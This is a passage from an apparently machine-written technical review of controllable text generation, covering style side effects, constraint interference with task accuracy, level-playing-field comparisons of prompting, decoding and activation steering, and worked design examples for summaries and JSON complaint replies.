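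Further gains required many more rewrites, because each doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Going from 4 rewrites to 128 takes five doublings, so even 128 rewrites could not have brought the error below about 0.25.

For comparison, Chang and colleagues trained the same model with reinforcement learning, using steering error as the penalty. Training changes the weights, so this isn't a test-time method, but it shows whether the model's habits can change. It took about a day and a half on four graphics processors. Each training request changed either difficulty or formality and left the other alone. These are the averages for 1,024 similar requests on new texts:

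| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one rewrite | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one rewrite | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A single rewrite from the trained model had a much smaller error than the best of 128 rewrites from the original model. But the improvement came from changing texts by the right amount, and side effects did not decrease.

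The original model's orthogonality score also overstates how well it avoids side effects, because it returned the text unchanged in 135 cases, where no side effects were possible. If those cases count as zero, the texts it did change averaged about 0.17, almost the same as the trained model.

Two other training runs suggest a trade-off between side effects and miscalibration. Penalizing only side effects cut orthogonality to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463. Penalizing only miscalibration lowered it to 0.542 but raised orthogonality to 0.366.

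Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes. Before training, orthogonality was 0.114 higher for changes in opposite directions than for changes in the same direction. After training, the difference was only 0.005, which they interpret as more independent control. However, the difference shrank mostly because same-direction results got worse, with orthogonality rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For opposite-direction requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

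Some individual rewrites did improve. In the farewell-party post, the trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Under the formula, the longer words add about 3.5 grades and the shorter sentences remove 3.9, so the post became more formal and slightly easier to read.

In another case, the trained model made a news article less formal by adding filler such as "like" and "totally". This lengthened the sentences and raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would find the chatty version harder, so some measured side effects come from the reading-grade formula.

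### Styles that come in bundles

Formulas can't measure qualities such as friendliness, so Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a model as the judge in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. Eight models answered messages with and without one of 13 style instructions, such as "be friendly". The judge then decided which of the two answers showed more of each style. The prompts asked for answers of about the same length so that length wouldn't distort the comparison.

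If an instruction had no effect on another style, the styled answer would win half the time. Win rates instead differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and 55.8% of pairs had a statistically significant shift of at least 10 points. Many of these shifts come from natural overlaps between styles, such as expert answers also sounding professional.

Other side effects could be ones the user doesn't want. In everyday conversations, asking for a friendly answer made it less professional in six of the eight models. One model's friendly answers added words like "wonderful" and "lovely", good wishes, and offers of further help.

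Some effects were asymmetric. Asking for a helpful answer made the answer more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing answer made it less helpful. A simple correlation between two styles has the same sign in both directions, so it can't explain this result. More likely, each instruction leads the model to different word choices and content.

Cho and colleagues found that correcting a side effect on one style usually weakened the original style. For each model and type of conversation, they picked a pair of styles in which inducing one strongly affected the other. Naming both styles in the prompt, as in "be friendly but professional", moved the affected style 28.5 points in the desired direction but weakened the original style by 13.5 points. Adding a steering vector for the affected style improved it by 19.2 points but weakened the original by 21.9. Some of the coupling may come from the judge,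 which could score warm replies as unprofessional.

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested finer control by requesting each attribute at five levels, from none to maximum. They then measured how well the judged order of the outputs matched the requested order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. These are some of the results for stories:

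| Model and attribute | Alone | Second attribute at a fixed level | Second attribute at random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-11B, humor (with persuasiveness) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-12B, humor (with persuasiveness) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-14B, humor (with persuasiveness) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-12B, clarity (with politeness) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-12B, formality (with assertiveness) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

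Adding a second attribute reduced control over the first by anywhere from almost nothing to most of it, depending on the model and the pair of attributes. Much of this loss appeared even when the target for the second attribute stayed at one level, so changes in that target can't be the main cause. Having a second style to follow seems to make the first harder to control.

### Constraints can damage the task itself

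A constraint can also affect whether the answer is correct. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using problems in mathematics, question answering and programming. They kept only the problems a model had solved, then turned features of its correct answer into constraints. If the answer had 20 sentences, for example, the new prompt might require at least 18. The model had therefore already solved the problem while meeting the constraints.

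*SustainScore* is the share of these problems that the model still solves with the constraints added:

$$\text{SustainScore}=\frac{\text{problems solved with and without the constraints}}{\text{problems solved without them}}$$

The main test added five constraints, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 91.4%, across the three kinds of task. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94.3% of its successes in mathematics but only 50.8% in programming.

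Some failures were reasoning errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In other cases, the model met a constraint in a way that broke the answer. When a prompt required the keyword "close" in a function or variable name, Gemini 2.5 Flash renamed the function that the task had specified, so its answer failed even though the code's logic was correct.

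Qi and colleagues increased the number of keyword constraints on mathematics problems from 1 to 16. The eight models tested met over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five constraints, and a test that checks only the keywords would not detect it.

Longer prompts might have caused the failures, so Qi and colleagues also reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained prompts without adding constraints. They call the resulting loss negligible, but it averaged 5.4 percentage points across six models, about half the 10.6 points lost with constraints. Rewording lowers the score partly because the score includes only problems the model had already solved, so any change to the prompt can lose successes but can't gain new ones.

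Attention to the constraints was also higher in failed answers than in successful ones, especially near the end. This is a reason for caution about methods that strengthen attention to instructions, though it doesn't prove that attention caused the failures.

Qi and colleagues didn't test summaries. The equivalent failure would be a summary that meets all five targets but misstates what the committee decided.

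### Why failures can still look independent

These findings seem to conflict with Vasileva's result that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. One reason for the difference is that her constraints mostly concern words, counts and formats that a program can check, while the studies of side effects include broad styles such as formality and friendliness, which depend on many of the same word choices.

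The studies also measure different things. Chang and colleagues record every shift in an attribute, even if that attribute has no target, whereas a pass-or-fail test detects a shift only if it breaks a constraint in the prompt.

Adding one rule can make another much harder to follow even when failures on the two rules are uncorrelated. Suppose a model avoids commas 90% of the time when that is the only rule, but 60% of the time when it must also write exactly 50 words. If that 60% rate is the same whether or not the model gets the word count right, failures on the two rules are uncorrelated. Detecting the effect requires comparing outputs with and without the added rule, much as Harada and colleagues did.

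If meeting one constraint tends to break another, their failures should be negatively correlated. Only one of Vasileva's 601 pairs of constraints showed a clear negative correlation, but her program had removed combinations that were impossible to satisfy, so some of the strongest conflicts would never have reached the models.

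## Which approach does best when they are compared on equal terms?

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on data and scorers they chose. Two papers can report 90% control of sentiment but use different prompts and classifiers, so the figures don't show which method works better. A fair comparison must use the same inputs and scoring for every method.

### Twelve systems under one set of rules

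Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran 12 systems under shared conditions. To avoid picking favourites, they searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, in September 2023 and narrowed the results step by step:

| Requirement | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search, without duplicates | 380 |
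| Deals with controlled generation | 201 |
| Presents a new model or method | 110 |
| Controls sentiment, topic or keywords | 44 |
| Has public code and a trained model | 10 |
| Uses topics that match the other systems' | 8 |

The comparison also included PPLM and CTRL, which many of these papers used as baselines, and two general models controlled only by prompts, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. The systems continued up to 7,231 opening texts, with three random seeds each. Three classifiers checked whether each resulting text had the right sentiment or topic, and the main score for a single attribute is the average of their results.

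For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original papers:

| System and attribute | First published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
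| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell. Lorandi and Belz attribute the drops to conditions in the original papers that favoured the new method, such as the choice of a single classifier. GeDi's sentiment score for the same texts was 97.6%, 95.0% or 81.0%, depending on which of the three classifiers was used.

DExperts scored about 50% with all three classifiers, so a change of classifier can't explain its result. Each system wrote one positive and one negative continuation of every opening, so a system that ignored the request would be right half the time. Another system, Multi CTG, had to match a requested combination of sentiment and topic, out of eight possible combinations. It succeeded 12.5% of the time, which is exactly the rate expected by chance. Scores this close to chance suggest that the control signal never took effect in the re-run, so they are poor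 evidence against the methods.

The conditions were also less equal than the title suggests. PPLM steered GPT-2 medium, while the largest prompted model had 70 billion parameters, so the scores depend on the model as well as the method. Four of the systems, including Prior CTG, train or fine-tune the model that writes the text, so they are not test-time methods.

### When both attributes have to be right

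Five systems also had to control sentiment and topic together. For this test, a majority of the three classifiers decided whether each attribute was right:

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompt without examples | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B, prompt without examples | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
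| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Earlier papers usually reported the average. On average, Prior CTG gets an attribute right three times out of four, but almost half of its texts miss at least one. In every row, the rate of getting both attributes right (last column) is within two percentage points of the sentiment rate multiplied by the topic rate, so failures on the two attributes look almost independent.

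In their discussion, Lorandi and Belz name PPLM as the best system at controlling both attributes, but Prior CTG scores two points higher in their figures. PPLM's score may also overstate its performance, because their list of topic labels includes only science and technology for PPLM. All systems did best on that topic, and the prompted models also had to cover world news, sport and business.

One paper concludes that specialized systems consistently beat general-purpose models, but its sentiment results support this only weakly. Llama 2 scored 90.7% on sentiment with a simple prompt, two points below the best system and well above the specialized systems PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW. It did much worse on topic, perhaps because the prompt asked for text with a "World" topic without explaining that "World" meant international news, as it does in AG News, the collection of news articles used to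 train the topic classifiers.

Adding the second attribute hardly affected Llama 2. By majority vote, its sentiment score fell from 89.1% to 87.6% and its topic score from 56.0% to 55.7%. But Prior CTG's topic score fell from 82.7% to 64.9%.

The specialized systems build on GPT-2 and other small models, and both prompted models date from 2023, so the ranking doesn't show how current models compare.

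### Prompting against decoding

A year earlier, Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They compared methods on the same 7-billion-parameter models and paid people to score the texts from 1 to 10. These are the scores for Mistral 7B Instruct. NeuroLogic, like FUDGE, reweights candidate tokens, but it judges each one by writing out a likely continuation:

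| Task | Prompt without examples | FUDGE | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxicity | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 |
| Positive sentiment | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 |
| World news | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 |
| Sensational style | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 |
| Exciting story | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 |

Ashok also did these five tasks by hand, and the prompted model's score was within 0.1 points of Ashok's on each. The older methods were developed with models such as GPT-2, which follow instructions poorly, so for years a plain prompt was not a serious competitor.

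Prompting did less well on structure. In one set of tests, it produced exactly ten words 14% of the time and NeuroLogic 9%. When the target was exactly two sentences, prompting succeeded 92% of the time and NeuroLogic every time. These results are also historical, and each covers only one attribute.

*From Words to Widgets* provides a newer test with up to three attributes. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes a writing tool with sliders for qualities such as "funny" or "formal". At each token, Qwen3-8B computes probabilities with and without the attribute in the prompt, and the program multiplies the difference by the slider's value $\lambda_a$:

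$$\log P(x)=\log P_{\text{prompt}}(x)+\sum_a\lambda_a\left[\log P(x\mid a)-\log P(x\mid\text{no }a)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The competing method put each level in the prompt as a number, such as "formality: 2/7". A model then rated how strongly each text showed the attribute on a scale from 1 to 7. With perfect control, raising the requested level by one would raise the rating by one. The increase averaged 0.58 with the sliders and 0.31 with numbers in the prompt. The sliders' advantage was 0.29 with one attribute, 0.40 with two and 0.17 with three.

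This is good evidence that decoding gives finer control over the strength of a style, though not as strong as the averages suggest. The test used values of $\lambda$ from −10 to 10, but the finished tool offers only 0 to 3. Part of the measured range therefore came from suppressing attributes, which users of the tool can't do. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

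Prompting still worked better for 5 of the 35 qualities, including warmth and friendliness. The tool also leaves word counts, languages and other strict choices in the prompt, because a slider can't enforce them.

### Prompting against activation steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on 500 concepts at each of four places inside two Gemma 2 models. A judge model scored whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The harmonic mean of the three scores runs from 0 to 2:

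| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, which researchers then label and use as steering vectors. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the 2-billion-parameter model, where its best score was 0.633, compared with 0.698 for prompting. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting rose to about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 did not improve. Stronger models follow instructions better, so every alternative must score higher to match prompting.

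Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used supervision to choose and label the features, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original test, well below prompting.

The kind of target explains much of the gap. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested the same aims at three levels of detail, for instance being enthusiastic, using celebratory emphasis, and including the word "hooray". Averaging their results for Gemma-2-9B over language, sentiment and personality gives these scores out of 4:

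| Target | Prompt without examples | Difference between averages | RePS, a trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Manner of expression | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact wording | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Steering matches prompting on broad traits but does much worse on exact wording. Many concepts in *AxBench* concerned particular tokens, which probably lowered steering's scores. Better steering can match prompting for a broad choice such as the language of an answer. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), prompting scored an average of 96.6% over nine models for answering in German, compared with 94.7% for an ordinary steering vector and 97.1% for a gated one.

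These comparisons test steering on one attribute at a time. They also use small open models, since companies seldom give outsiders access to the activations of their strongest models. For frontier models, the practical choice is therefore among methods that use only text.

### When the scorer misleads

A method that uses a classifier to choose its output tends to score well on that classifier, whether or not the text improves. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 10% of texts that lack an attribute, and a program generates eight drafts that all lack it. The chance that the classifier accepts at least one is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. If the program keeps an accepted draft and the same classifier then grades the results, the measured success rate would be 57% when the true rate is zero.

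Ashok and Póczos saw signs of this in one of their baselines, which generated several texts and returned the one with the highest classifier score. For sensational style, human raters gave the selected texts 6.75, compared with 7.08 for the model's ordinary output. For exciting stories, selection made almost no difference (6.75 and 6.76). Ashok and Póczos recommend training two classifiers and using one only for evaluation.

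Tuning a method's strength raises the same issue. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of steering in diffusion language models, tries 20 strengths and picks the one with the highest classifier confidence among those with acceptable fluency. It then reports that same confidence as its result. When it steers several attributes, it maximizes their average confidence, so a high score on one attribute can offset a low score on another.

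Wu and colleagues used their judge's scores on half of the instructions to choose the steering strength, and its scores on the other half to grade the results. This removes the benefit of lucky outputs, but not of any consistent bias in the judge, such as higher scores for answers that name the concept repeatedly. Such a bias would favour steering, because its strength was chosen from 14 options, so it can't explain why prompting won.

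Using several classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Lorandi and Belz's three topic classifiers were all trained on AG News, so they may share errors. A fair test also gives each method the same number of attempts, as PACO's comparison with joint revision does. It also checks any model used as a judge against people or a program, because lenient judges inflate scores.

A scorer that makes no errors can still measure the wrong thing. For example, "Nobody felt like shouting hooray" passes a test for the word "hooray" but expresses no enthusiasm. In Lorandi and Belz's keyword test, C BART, a fine-tuned model, included all the required words every time, while Llama 2 did so in 28% of texts. C BART would therefore rank first on keywords alone, but its fluency score was 9.7, compared with 13.2 for Llama 2, and only one system scored lower than C BART.

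The five attribute scores for a summary wouldn't reliably catch a false account of a decision either, so the evaluation needs a separate fact check.

### The approaches side by side

No single approach suits every attribute, and the access a user has often rules out half of them:

| Approach | Access needed | Anything trained | Generations | Best suited to | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
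| Single prompt | Text only | Nothing | 1 | Topic, tone, language | Misses exact counts |
| Measured revision | Text only | Nothing if a program can measure the attribute | Usually 2 to 20 | Length, copying, density of names | Fixing one attribute disturbs another |
| Best-of-N | Text only | Nothing, or a classifier to score drafts | N | Anything with a reliable scorer | All drafts fail on the same hard request |
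| Sequential Monte Carlo | Control over unfinished texts, often probabilities too | Usually nothing | Several partial texts at once | Rules whose violation shows early | Deletes openings that would have succeeded |
| Weighted decoding | Next-token probabilities | Nothing with prompts, otherwise helper models | 1, often with several model runs per token | Strength of tone, sentiment or topic | Counts overlapping attributes twice |
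| Constrained decoding | Next-token probabilities | Nothing for masking, a small model for looking ahead | 1 | Formats, required words, length limits | Legal but unnatural text |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Nothing, or vectors and gates | 1 | Broad traits and styles | Vectors interfere, and exact details fail |

### A five-attribute summary through a text-only interface

Suppose the user wants the 60-word summary of the finance director's remarks on the budget, with 90% extractiveness and 15% specificity. If the model returns only text, the available methods are prompting, revision and selection.

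The prompt should give counts instead of percentages, here 54 words from the transcript and 9 named entities. If the transcript labels its speakers, a program can also extract the finance director's turns and mark them in the prompt, so the model has less to infer about who said what.

Starting with several independent drafts works better than starting with one, because a revision keeps many of the original's faults. A program measures each draft, and the next prompt includes the error and how to fix it, such as "cut six words that are not in the transcript". It makes sense to settle the topic and speaker first and correct the length last, because changing the content alters every count.

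The rule for choosing among drafts should reflect what the user will accept. Let $v_i$ be the measured value of a numerical attribute, $t_i$ its target and $\tau_i$ the largest acceptable miss. The program can keep the draft with the smallest value of

$$\max_i\frac{\lvert v_i-t_i\rvert}{\tau_i}$$

A value of 1 or less means the output meets all the numerical targets. In the earlier example of PACO's score, summary A missed three targets by 5 each, and summary B missed them by 1, 10 and 1. With a tolerance of 5 for each target, A scores 1 and passes, while B scores 2 and fails, although B has the lower average miss.

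Topic and speaker need a different check, because their similarity scores barely separate good summaries from bad ones. A person or a second model can compare the final text with the marked turns and check whether it is about the budget, reports the right speaker and is factually accurate. If no draft passes after eight or ten attempts, telling the user which target failed is more useful than continuing to sample.

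### A strict format with a soft tone on an open-weight model

Now suppose a company runs its own model to answer complaints. Each answer must be valid JSON with fixed fields, and the message field should sound forgiving. The company has access to the model's probabilities and activations, so it can use every approach in the table.

Constrained decoding should handle the format, with a check that enough tokens remain to close every bracket. The prompt should also describe the format, because masking illegal tokens distorts the text less when the model already gives most of its probability to legal ones.

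For the tone, a prompt is the easiest place to start. If its effect is too weak, the program can add weighted decoding inside the message field, where the wording is unconstrained. Whether weighting helps depends on the tone. In the slider experiment, it raised the response to a one-level change from 0.23 to 0.84 for "forgiving" but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.10 for "friendly".

When the two controls are combined, the tone control can't break the format, because no tone weight can bring back a blocked token. Format rules can still spoil the tone, for example if a tight length limit cuts the message off in the middle of an apology.

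The slider method needs three model runs per token for one tone, and one more run for each further tone. A steering vector needs only one run per token and may work as well for a broad trait, but the company should apply it only while the model is writing the message. Whichever method it picks, the company should tune the strength on one set of complaints and have people grade the tone on another.
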